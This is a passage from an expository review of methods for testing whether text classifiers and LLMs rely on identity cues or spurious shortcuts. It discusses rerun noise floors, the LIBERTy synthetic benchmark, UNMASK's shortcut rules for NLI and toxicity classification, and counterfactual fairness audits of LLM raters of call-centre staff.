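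All of the disagreement behind this average came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. In the other 75, all ten runs agreed. Across six LLMs, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor developer explained the ranking.

An LLM's *temperature* controls how randomly it picks its words. Setting it to zero removed the disagreement between runs in three of four models on the researchers' own computer, but a model hosted by a company still gave different answers 2.3% of the time. Taking the majority answer of five runs lowered Claude's floor by 39%. However, both methods change the system being tested. If the deployed system answers once at a higher temperature, the tester should measure it that way.

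A small pilot showed how easily noise can be mistaken for bias. It covered six decisions in each of four cases, for 24 comparisons. Six decisions flipped when the description of the patient changed from the reference to a Black woman on Medicaid, and five flipped even when the description stayed the same. Holding everything else fixed also proved difficult. The LLM had refused one prompt in the reference condition, and the replacement contained extra wording, which may have caused some of the five flips rather than chance.

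The comparison can also be misleading if the LLM's random choices are fixed when the identity changes but not when the same prompt is rerun. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) had LLMs assess the same patient under different races and sexes. Both versions in each pair used the same *seed*, the number that determines an LLM's random choices. With Gemma 3 12B, changing the stated identity altered 5.7% of decisions about strong opioids, while rerunning the same prompt with a new seed altered 17.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the paired versions shared a seed and the reruns didn't. When the paired versions had different seeds too, changing the identity altered 19.3% of decisions.

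In the larger second study, changing the patient's identity raised the flip rate by a median of only 0.5 percentage points over a rerun. But a shift of about 0.07 in every case's probability could produce that excess, because for a yes-or-no decision the excess is the square of the shift, and 0.07² ≈ 0.005.

Which decisions change also depends on the hardware. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran a language model on two kinds of graphics processor with slightly less precise arithmetic than usual, which changed some of its decisions. Of the decisions that changed on either processor, only 38% changed on both. A noise floor measured on one machine may therefore not show which people are affected on another.

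Many ordinary text classifiers, such as those built on BERT, make no random choices, so rerunning them gives practically the same output and their noise floor is close to zero. Paraphrasing the text can still change their predictions. Even for an LLM, exceeding the noise floor isn't enough to show reliance on the target attribute. Yang and colleagues compared the MedPerturb edits with both repeated runs and paraphrases. Fourteen of 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded the noise from reruns, including two gender swaps on the 70B model. Twelve of the 14, including both gender swaps, showed no significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing. The two tests used different statistics, which may explain some of the gap.

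### Showing that an effect is small

Showing that an attribute barely matters requires a different kind of test. Young and Matthews chose a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter. They counted a difference as small only if its whole 90% confidence interval lay inside that margin. With a margin of one point on a pain scale from 0 to 10, all 574 differences between patient groups passed. In the 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences also passed with a margin of a quarter of a point.

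Their evidence on opioids was weaker. Of the 238 differences in how often the LLMs offered an opioid, 170 passed with a margin of five percentage points. The first of their two studies had only six cases and could not rule out differences of about 20 points. Both studies found few or no significant differences, but there is good evidence that any difference is small only for the pain ratings.

Standardized effect sizes can create the opposite problem by making a trivial effect look large. *Cohen's d_z* is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, so a large value, like the d that Sourati and colleagues reported, may mean only that the shifts are consistent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) points this out in a study of LLMs that answer surveys as invented people. It changes each invented person's gender, job role or education, and also divides the average shift by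 the variation among human answers, which better indicates how large the shift is. With 100 invented people, reruns alone produced an average absolute d_z of about 0.09.

A shift that flips almost no predictions may still matter if somebody later changes how the system turns probabilities into decisions. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested decision models on questions about people that the text didn't contain enough information to answer. One commercial model chose "unknown" 99.5% of the time and so looked almost free of bias, but the probabilities it gave the other options leaned towards stereotypes. The paper cites another study in which removing the "unknown" option turned such abstentions into confident stereotyped answers.

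## Do LLM edits recover the true effect?

To find out whether an LLM's edit gives the right answer, you would have to compare it with the text the same person would have written if, say, she had been a man. That text doesn't exist, so the tests described so far used human edits of the restaurant reviews and GPT-4's edits of the tweets in its place. Gat and colleagues point out that producing the real counterfactual requires knowing the complete process that generated the text, which nobody knows for human writing.

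Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoided this problem by designing the process that produces the texts. They wrote equations that determine the facts about an imaginary person and had GPT-4o turn those facts into a text. Since they know all the inputs, they can change one fact, run the process again and see what the text would have been.

They built three collections this way. In the first, a nurse answers questions from a human resources officer, and a classifier predicts whether the nurse experiences verbal violence, physical violence or neither at work. The second contains personal statements by job applicants, which Toker and colleagues call CVs, and the classifier rates the applicant. The third contains posts to a medical forum, which the classifier sorts into migraine, sinusitis and influenza. The changes affect the identity of the nurse and of the CV's supposed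 writer, but in the forum posts they affect only the symptoms.

### One nurse, two interviews

The equations form a *structural causal model*, in which each attribute depends on the attributes that influence it and on a random number. In the nurse model, gender G is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and race R is 0 for African American, 1 for Hispanic, 2 for white and 3 for Asian. The nurse's department is

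D = 0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + ε, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3

where ε is the random number. The values of D stand for family practice, intensive care, psychiatry and emergency, in that order. Similar equations set the nurse's experience, licence, seniority and exposure to violence.

GPT-4o receives the resulting facts, but not the equations, and writes the interview. To make the texts more varied, it also gets a randomly chosen list of interview questions and some invented details about the nurse's life.

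One of the interviews is with James, a 43-year-old African American man who works in psychiatry. To make his *structural counterfactual* as a woman, Toker and colleagues follow three steps:

1. They keep all the random inputs from the original. James's ε isn't published, but suppose it was 0.8. His department was then 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, psychiatry.
2. They change the gender to female.
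3. They recalculate everything that gender influences and have GPT-4o write the interview again. The department is now 0 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the nurse works in intensive care.

The correct label can change too. In the equation for violence, being a man adds 0.5 to the score and each step up in department adds another 0.5. The score therefore falls by 1, half directly from the change in gender and half through the department. If the remaining random number has its average value, the label changes from physical to verbal violence.

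In the new interview, the nurse now works in intensive care but is still 43, has the same ten years of experience and is still learning Spanish. The interviewer also no longer uses a name, and some questions come in a different order. James first trained for a higher licence than the one he holds, while the woman trained for her current licence from the start.

None of those differences follows from the equations. In an edited text they would count as off-target changes, but here they are part of the right answer by definition, because GPT-4o wrote them when it received the new facts. Similarly, in one of the CVs, raising the applicant's socioeconomic status from low to medium also led GPT-4o to add that she had taken opportunities to lead teams, which a recruiter might well care about.

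Toker and colleagues describe the resulting effects as exact because they ran GPT-4o at temperature zero. But the output of a model hosted by a company can still vary at that setting. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran GPT-4o ten times at temperature zero on eight multiple-choice tasks. All ten outputs were identical for 0% to 46% of the questions, depending on the task, and longer outputs tended to vary more across the models they tested. LIBERTy's texts average over 300 words, so some of the differences between the two interviews may be due to chance.

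There are ways to avoid this. Atil and colleagues got the same output every time when they ran a small open model on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations. Another option is to record the random numbers used to choose each word and reuse them, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does with the Gumbel method described above.

Thirteen annotators checked a sample of LIBERTy's texts. On average, 94% of the facts that GPT-4o was supposed to convey were stated or could be inferred, but in the CVs it was 85%. Toker and colleagues think GPT-4o may have left out socially sensitive facts. If a CV doesn't reveal the applicant's race, changing the race in the equations can affect a classifier's output only through other facts or through chance differences in wording.

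### Scoring the estimates

Once they had the true effects, Toker and colleagues tested how well other methods could estimate them. For the LLM edits, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the original text and asked it to change one attribute. The prompt listed the confounders to hold fixed and the mediators that might need to change. They compared these edits with several kinds of matching.

LIBERTy estimated effects on five language models used as classifiers. DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5 were fine-tuned on LIBERTy's texts, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o were prompted with instructions and not fine-tuned.

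*Error distance* is the average of the three errors used for the tweets above, so zero is perfect.

*Order-faithfulness* measures whether a method ranks two changes correctly. Write e₁ and e₂ for the true effects of two changes to the same text, and m₁ and m₂ for the estimates. Each is a list with one number per class. The score is the share of classes for which e₁ − e₂ and m₁ − m₂ have the same sign. In this invented example, the classes are weak, promising and outstanding applicants:

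| | Weak | Promising | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of changing gender | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| True effect of a higher degree | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| True difference | +0.25 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Estimated effect of changing gender | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Estimated effect of a higher degree | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Estimated difference | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.08 |

The signs agree for two of the three classes, so order-faithfulness is 0.67. The estimates for the degree are only about half as large as they should be, but that doesn't lower the score. This makes the measure suitable for methods that rate importance on their own scale.

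These are the averages over all five classifiers. For the first two kinds of matching, the table shows the better of two similar methods.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Error, nurses | Error, CVs | Error, symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM edits | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Matching on general similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted attributes | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
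| Matching with a model trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

On the restaurant reviews, LLM edits had been far more accurate than matching. Here they came last of these four.

Choosing signs at random would give an order-faithfulness of about 0.5. Without Llama, the LLM edits average about 0.54, slightly better than chance, but they appear no better than chance when Llama is included. For Llama on the symptom posts, the edits scored only 0.10, probably because of ties. If two edits both leave the output unchanged, the estimated difference is zero and matches neither sign.

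The edits did better at ranking whole attributes by the size of their average effect. In the nurse interviews, they put 77% of pairs of attributes in the right order, compared with 86% for the best matching method. When GPT-4o was the classifier, both methods got 20 of the 21 pairs right. On the symptom posts, the edits ordered only 48% of pairs correctly.

Gat and colleagues proved that counterfactual approximations rank average effects correctly if the classifier's average output on the approximations equals its average output on the real counterfactuals. The symptom posts show that an LLM's edits can be far from meeting this condition.

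### Why did the ranking reverse?

Toker and colleagues argue that the earlier result measured the wrong thing. People and LLMs both edit a review by changing as few words as possible, so an LLM can come close to a human edit without reproducing what the customer would have written after a different experience. In LIBERTy, the edit has to reflect the process that generated the text, and Gemini had no data from that process.

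In the nurse example, Gemini might have learned that gender can influence a nurse's department, but it cannot determine that a woman with James's random inputs would work in intensive care. If its edit leaves her in psychiatry, the estimate misses half of the true change in the violence score.

Unknown knock-on effects don't seem to be the main problem, because the edits did better where there were more of them. In the symptom posts, five of the seven symptoms influence no other symptom, so Gemini could remove a patient's dizziness, for example, without changing any other symptom. Yet the edits had their largest error on these posts and their smallest on the nurse interviews, where five of the seven attributes influence others.

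Telling Gemini more about the causal graph brought little or no benefit. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CVs and report that the one naming both confounders and mediators worked best. But in their own figures, a prompt that listed all the attributes without saying which were confounders or mediators did slightly better on all three fine-tuned classifiers, with an average error of 0.54 compared with about 0.57.

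Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o wrote the reference texts. When a symptom disappears, GPT-4o writes a whole new post. In one case, it removed the patient's fatigue but also rearranged the rest and added that the symptoms made it hard to keep up with a niece and nephew. A careful editor that removed only the fatigue would score worse if the classifier reacted to the other changes. Matching has an advantage because its candidates are all texts that GPT-4o wrote from the same equations, while Gemini's edits mix its own prose with GPT-4o's.

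To separate these explanations, someone could tell Gemini exactly which facts change, including the new department. If its errors remained large, they would have to come from its writing rather than its causal knowledge. Regenerating each original from unchanged facts with a slightly reworded prompt would also show how much of the "true effect" comes from GPT-4o's rewriting.

The winning method deserves some suspicion too. It uses a model trained to predict the label, and counts two texts as similar when that model represents them similarly. This should tend to favor matches with the same label as the original, which would push the estimated effect towards zero. On the restaurant reviews, Gat and colleagues found that such a matcher had an error of 0.66, the same as picking a match at random, and a direction error worse than random. Toker and colleagues credit the method's success in LIBERTy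 to what the model learned about the task, but they don't explain why similar training failed on the restaurant reviews.

The matcher also resembled one of the classifiers, DeBERTa, since both are fine-tuned encoders, a type of language model. Its error was 0.16 when the classifier was DeBERTa but 0.48 when it was GPT-4o. For GPT-4o on the CVs, LLM edits had the lower error, 0.43 against 0.50. In the nurse interviews, they also beat matching on general similarity. The reversal is therefore clearest for symptoms and less clear for the identity of a speaker or writer.

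Toker and colleagues say it doesn't matter that their equations are unrealistic, because they aim to explain what a classifier does, not how the world works. That defence holds for measuring how a classifier responds to these texts, but the methods might rank differently on human writing, because the ranking depends on how the reference texts were produced.

There is some evidence that classifiers behave differently on structured synthetic text than on more natural text. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs identify the concepts that separated the classes they had predicted. The LLMs arrived at similar concepts on structured synthetic tasks, including LIBERTy's symptom posts, but each relied on its own concepts on more natural text. A method that works for every classifier on LIBERTy may therefore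 be less consistent on real posts.

### How strongly did the classifiers respond to race, gender and age?

LIBERTy can also measure how much the classifiers' predictions change. For each structural counterfactual, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the classifier's probabilities. The total is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if all the probability moves to other classes. The last column of the table shows how much the correct label changes under the equations.

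| Attribute changed | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | T5, fine-tuned | Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1, instructions only | GPT-4o, instructions only | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses: race | 0.350 | 0.421 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Nurses: gender | 1.192 | 0.743 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Nurses: age | 0.758 | 0.512 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| CVs: race | 0.715 | 0.742 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
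| CVs: gender | 0.432 | 0.398 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| CVs: age | 0.613 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.913 |

The two models that received only instructions were mostly less sensitive than the fine-tuned ones. Toker and colleagues believe this reflects deliberate training against demographic bias. The main exception was GPT-4o's response to race in the nurse interviews, which was the strongest of the five and well above the true effect.

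This may be partly due to the prompt, which listed race, gender, age and four other factors as known to be linked to workplace violence. GPT-4o may also have reacted to the nurse's department rather than race. The structural counterfactual measures a total effect, so changing a nurse's race often changes the department as well, and GPT-4o was more sensitive to department (1.203) than to any other attribute.

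The equations support this reading. Changing race moves the department score by an average of 0.67 before rounding, changing gender moves it by 0.5, and changing age doesn't move it. GPT-4o's sensitivities fall in the same order, at 0.724 for race, 0.594 for gender and 0.300 for age.

The equations also suggest why GPT-4o overshot the true effect. Each step up the race scale directly lowers the violence score by 0.2, but it also raises the department score by 0.4, which adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the violence score. The two effects nearly cancel, so the total effect is small. GPT-4o had no way to learn the direct effect, which exists only because of how the equations number the races. If GPT-4o responded to the department alone, nothing would cancel that effect, and it would look very sensitive to race. Changing a nurse's race while keeping the department fixed would test this.

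Llama's results need a different explanation because its sensitivity in the nurse interviews was between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven attributes, even though the true effects ranged from 0.484 to 1.271. A classifier that used the nurse's details would be unlikely to respond about equally to all of them. The measure counts changes in either direction, so any rewording raises it, and 0.22 may simply be how much Llama's output changes whenever GPT-4o rewrites an interview. A paraphrase baseline would show how much of the other models' sensitivity also comes from rewording.

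In the CVs, race and gender affect the applicant's rating only through education. GPT-4o had low sensitivity to race, but it also responded to education only half as strongly as the equations would require (0.679 compared with 1.357). Its sensitivity to race was 61% of its sensitivity to education, compared with 55% to 65% for the three fine-tuned models. Training against bias could explain its low sensitivity to race, but GPT-4o may instead have given less weight to the applicant's degree without treating race specially.

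Among the fine-tuned models, Qwen came closest to the true effects in the nurse interviews, and DeBERTa came closest in the CVs. In the nurse equations, men face more violence, so a classifier that learns to respond to gender will be more accurate than one that ignores it. Training on such data therefore rewards reliance on demographics. Whether that reliance is acceptable is a separate question, discussed below.

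## Can edits confirm shortcuts that nobody listed in advance?

In the tests described so far, the tester chose the target attribute, such as the writer's age or a patient's gender. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* also assumes that the tester knows the shortcut and all its possible values. But a classifier may rely on something that nobody thought to test. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have an LLM propose possible shortcuts, then use edits to test whether a classifier relies on them. The edits remove patterns of wording and are not meant to change who the writer is.

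Their main experiment concerns *natural language inference*. The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). This pair about temples in Nepal, slightly shortened, is a contradiction both before and after the edit:

| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Both Hindu and Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form, but all the stone towers are Hindu and all the white domes are Buddhist. | Both Hindu and Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form, and stone towers are Hindu while white domes are Buddhist. |
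| Hypothesis | Neither may take the pagoda form, because no one knows this construction style. | They cannot use the pagoda form, because this construction style is unknown. |

### From a guess to a rule

GPT-4o read 5,000 pairs from MNLI, a large training collection, in batches of 40, without seeing the correct labels. For each batch, it proposed up to five surface patterns that should not affect the answer, and wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One rule returns true if the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no". The original temple pair satisfies it because of "all" and "no".

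A second LLM, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each rule matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After this step and the removal of near-duplicates, 172 of 625 proposals remained. A program then ran every rule on all 5,000 pairs and compared the results with the labels.

About 83% of the pairs that satisfy the all/no rule are contradictions, or odds of about 5 to 1. About a third of the other pairs are contradictions, or odds of about 1 to 2. The *odds ratio* is the first odds divided by the second, or about 10. Ravuru and Srivastava kept rules whose odds ratio was at least 1.5 and statistically significant, both in 70% of the pairs and in the 30% they had held back. They ranked the rules by a mix of odds ratio, precision and how often each pattern occurred, and took the top ten.

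### A pattern in the data may go unused

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) suggests that negation predicts contradiction because workers who need to write a false hypothesis often just negate the premise. In SNLI, a similar collection, "nobody is" occurs in 1,784 hypotheses, and every one is a contradiction. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

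That result means a classifier could do fairly well without the premise, but one given both sentences may still use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, picked pairs that a weaker model had got right from the hypothesis alone or from simple counts of words and phrases. They then edited the premise by hand so that the correct answer changed. For the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara. On 300 such SNLI pairs, a classifier given both sentences was right 73% of the time, so it mostly used the premise, even though its training data would have let it do fairly well without it. It was right only 42% of the time when the answer changed from neutral to entailment.

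Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a test without edits. They took pairs that contain a pattern but whose correct label differs from the one the pattern predicts, and checked whether the classifier wrongly chose the predicted label more often than it did when the pattern was absent. It did for all ten patterns, with both BERT and RoBERTa. But pairs with and without a pattern can differ in many other ways, so the deciding test used edits.

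### Editing the pattern out

GPT-4o rewrote each pair to make the rule false without changing the correct answer. A program then ran the rule on the new pair, and Qwen3-32B labelled the pair without being shown the intended answer. When an attempt failed, GPT-4o got feedback and tried again. The same edits were used for both classifiers, neither of which was involved in making or checking them.

Ravuru and Srivastava counted a classifier as relying on a pattern if removing the pattern lowered the probability of the label tied to it by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p < 0.01 in a paired t-test. They trained each classifier three times from different random starting points and got the same verdicts each time.

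| Pattern | Predicts | Odds ratio | Pairs edited | Change for BERT, points | BERT relies on it? | RoBERTa? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Over half the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
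| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in one sentence only | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | yes | no |
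| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | no | no |

BERT relied on nine patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither model was found to rely on the pattern with the highest odds ratio, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong pattern in the data.

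The principle is right, but this pattern is a poor example of it. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than removing either of two patterns that passed. It failed because only 27 pairs were available, so the 95% confidence interval runs very roughly from −17 to +2 points. Ravuru and Srivastava put the chance of detecting an effect of this size at 34%, and at their stricter threshold of 0.01 it would be about 15%. Every pair with this pattern also has a negation word in the hypothesis, and both classifiers relied on negation words. The test therefore doesn't show whether they use the pattern. More pairs would help settle this at little cost, since the whole inference run took under $10 in LLM fees.

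RoBERTa's three other failures vary in strength. For "there" or "is" followed by "no", its average change was almost exactly zero over 78 pairs. For "and" or "but" followed by "never", the drop had a p-value of 0.099, which is weak support for Ravuru and Srivastava's description of RoBERTa as "immune".

### How much of the drop is due to the pattern?

The original temple pair satisfies four of the rules that predict contradiction, and all four depend on the "no" in the hypothesis. GPT-4o had instructions to remove as many patterns at once as it could, and here it removed all four. Suppose BERT's probability of contradiction fell from 0.95 to 0.85. The study would record that 0.10 drop under each of the four patterns, so the recorded drops would add up to 0.40. Each one is the effect of the whole edit, so Ravuru and Srivastava describe it as an upper bound on the pattern's own effect.

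This holds only if the edit removes the pattern and nothing else in the edit offsets the effect. In the temple pair, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The hypothesis is still negative, but the negation rule no longer matches because its list contains "can't" but not "cannot". The prompt had forbidden synonyms outside that list. If BERT reacts to "cannot" much as it does to "no", the measured effect will understate its reliance on negation.

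Edits can also change the correct answer. A reviewer audited 100 accepted edits, half from the inference task and half from a toxicity task, and judged that 94 kept the right label, including 45 of the 50 inference edits. The five inference edits that failed had softened the original, for example from "never" to "rarely", and a more lenient reader might have passed them all.

An error rate of 10% could produce effects as large as most of those in the table. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect, fully confident classifier's probability of contradiction would fall by 10 points on average. The softened pairs were borderline, so their real contribution is probably smaller, but the audit covered only five edits per pattern, too few to show which results they affected.

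The edited pairs also came from the training data, and their correct label was the one the pattern predicts. BERT probably gave that label a probability close to 1 for many of them, so almost any rewording could lower the average. The study has no matched paraphrases to measure how much rewording alone lowers it.

RoBERTa received the same edits as BERT, but for three of the contradiction patterns its probability fell by less than 3 points, while BERT's fell by 7 to 10. Edits that broke the label should have lowered both probabilities, so they probably don't explain most of BERT's drop. BERT may still be more sensitive to rewording in general. This comparison isn't available for the six patterns that affected both classifiers.

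Adding a pattern to texts that lack it would be a useful second test. *RewardExplainer*, which studies reward models, accepts an explanation only if adding a behaviour to an answer raises its score and removing the behaviour lowers it. For one reward model, 59% of the best explainer's proposals passed the removal test but only 48% passed both, so about 11% passed removal but failed when the behaviour was added.

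### Why did no sentiment words pass?

Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the procedure with BERT on film reviews from SST-2, which contains short sentences, and IMDB, which contains full reviews. All the patterns were groups of words or phrases that express an opinion, such as "stupid" and "crap" or "superb" and "excellent", and their average odds ratio was about 5. Only five of the ten patterns on SST-2 and eight of the ten on IMDB occurred often enough to test, and none of those passed. Removing them lowered the probability of the associated label by an average of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

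They say they expected this because sentiment words express what the task measures. But that is a reason to expect the opposite, since a classifier that judges sentiment well should respond to "stupid" in a review.

This may be because the edit has to keep the correct label. For example, an invented review that says "A stupid plot, and I walked out after an hour" could become "The plot made no sense, and I walked out after an hour." The edit removes "stupid" but keeps the criticism, so a competent classifier's prediction should barely change. The result suggests that BERT doesn't depend on these particular words when the rest of the review expresses the same opinion, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores them. Full reviews average 231 words and usually contain plenty of other evidence of the writer's opinion.

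Another experiment in the same study supports this conclusion. Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions in BERT's internal representation that corresponded to the eight IMDB patterns, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%, so BERT was clearly using something closely related to those words. However, the sentiment test used only one classifier, trained once, and the human audit included no sentiment edits.

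They contrast sentiment words with negation, which they call logically independent of the answer in an inference task. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, disagree. In one of their examples, the premise says that a difference compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis says that it "will not grow". Without "not", nobody could tell that the pair is a contradiction. They measure two things:

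- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature were different.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would produce the label in question.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a classifier should ignore it. Negation scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency. Even a perfect reader has to use it, but a classifier would be wrong to predict contradiction whenever "not" appears.

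Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "spurious", which *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) separates. In the first, every correlation between a single feature and a label is spurious, because context can always reverse what a word means. In the second, a correlation is spurious if it has no direct causal explanation. "Not" and "stupid" are spurious in the first sense, but neither is purely spurious in the second.

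For a necessary feature, it makes more sense to keep the feature and change the correct answer. Román Jaimes did this by leaving the hypothesis alone and having an LLM edit the premise. A classifier that relied only on "nobody is" would give the same answer to both versions and get one of them wrong. The classifier he tested was right on 81.6% of the individual premise-hypothesis pairs but got both versions right only 63.5% of the time.

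In this design, the new context may be harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues tested whether classifiers wrongly predict entailment when two sentences share many words. RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2% of non-entailment pairs from HANS, a test set that uses constructions such as the passive, but on 93.6% of similar pairs from MNLI.

### Toxicity and mentions of identity

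Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the procedure to toxicity classifiers trained on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that records which identity groups each comment mentions. *WILDS* (2020), which turned the collection into a benchmark, states that it is concerned with comments that mention a group, not comments written by the group's members.

The patterns that GPT-4o found are also mostly about who the text mentions. Of the ten that passed the statistical tests, six contain words for religious, racial or sexual identities, and a seventh covers terms such as "racism" and "sexism". The other three are frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". None of the ten is a clear sign of the writer's age, gender or job.

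Both classifiers relied on all ten patterns, and the effects were far larger than for inference. In one training run of BERT, removing religious terms lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 points, and removing insults lowered it by 67. GPT-4o again removed several patterns at once, so a comment that called a religious group stupid could count towards both figures. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, every pattern except interjections (p = 0.068) still passed for BERT.

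The result for insults is hard to reconcile with the explanation for sentiment. Insults express toxicity much as sentiment words express sentiment, and "stupid" was in the lists for both tasks. If words that express what the task measures were bound to fail, insults should have failed too, but they had the largest effect of all.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the rules to retrain only the final layer of each classifier, on comments chosen so that each pattern occurred equally often with each label. They measured success by *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any of 16 groups, made up of toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identities.

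| Worst-group accuracy | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 58.97% | 55.66% |
| After, with all ten patterns | 70.67% | 72.12% |
| After, without interjections | 71.84% | 71.91% |

BERT's average accuracy fell only from 92.59% to 90.99%. An earlier study reached 70.1% using the same method with human labels for the groups, so the automatic rules appear to be a good substitute for those labels.

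The improvement provides little evidence about whether the edits gave the right answers. Dropping the one pattern that failed the stricter test raised BERT's figure by 1.17 points, which is less than the variation between training runs, and slightly lowered RoBERTa's. A classifier that relies less on the patterns, as measured by the edits, is also not necessarily better. On the inference task, retraining BERT's final layer in this way reduced the average effect of removing a pattern by 62%, but accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by 3.4 points and accuracy on HANS did not improve.

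### Shortcuts that no rule can express

Every pattern in UNMASK has to fit into a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes topic and style, and many signs of a writer's identity are in the style. A rule can look for "omg" but can't recognize that a text sounds like a teenager wrote it. The list also depends on which LLM proposes the patterns. When a different model, gpt-oss-120b, proposed them for the inference task, an LLM judged that the two top-ten lists had eight patterns in common.

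In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) avoid the restriction to code. They show an LLM 30 applications for jobs, loans or university places and ask what might influence a decision about the applicant. The LLM describes each attribute in words and explains how to make it more or less prominent. Other LLMs then decide on up to 2,500 pairs of edited applications, and the researchers use McNemar's test to check whether the decisions change more often in one direction than the other.

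This method found cues about the writer that nobody had listed in advance. A more formal tone raised loan approvals by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points in two versions of Google's Gemma 3. Signs of English proficiency raised them by 2.1 to 4.8 points in three models. Arcuschin and colleagues report only attributes that rarely appeared in a model's stated reasons for its decision, so attributes that appeared there more often may also have affected the decisions.

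The check on the edits rejected 42% of the proposed attributes because changing them was likely to change something else too. Attributes that run through a whole text are probably the hardest to isolate, so the check may discard many signs of who the writer is. The method can also miss any attribute that the LLM doesn't propose. In five runs with one model on the loan task, the method found gender bias every time but a preference for proficient English in only four.

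## What have tests found about identity, and does the cue matter?

Employers, schools and hospitals have begun to use or try out LLMs to rate call-centre staff, grade students' work and decide how urgently patients need care. Researchers have audited all three uses by changing signs of a person's identity and checking whether the rating, grade or decision changed. The audits differ in whose identity they change and how the text signals it.

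### Rating call-centre staff

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 LLMs on 3,000 transcripts of real customer calls. The edits changed the apparent identity of the agent, the employee whose work the LLM was rating. Each LLM answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had greeted the customer, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. It also wrote coaching notes, which can inform decisions about pay and promotion.

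Some edits changed only the agent's name, for example from John to Sathya. Others also added a few words associated with the group, such as a "Gracias" for a Hispanic agent or an "Inshallah" for a Muslim one. A third kind left the conversation alone and put extra information above it, such as the agent's earlier scores. These are the flip rates, averaged over the 18 LLMs:

| What changed | Flip rate |
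|---|---|
| Name suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name suggesting another religion | 6.3% |
| Name and pronouns, to change gender | 6.8% |
| Name and added words suggesting another ethnicity | 9.7% |
| Name and added words suggesting another religion | 9.2% |
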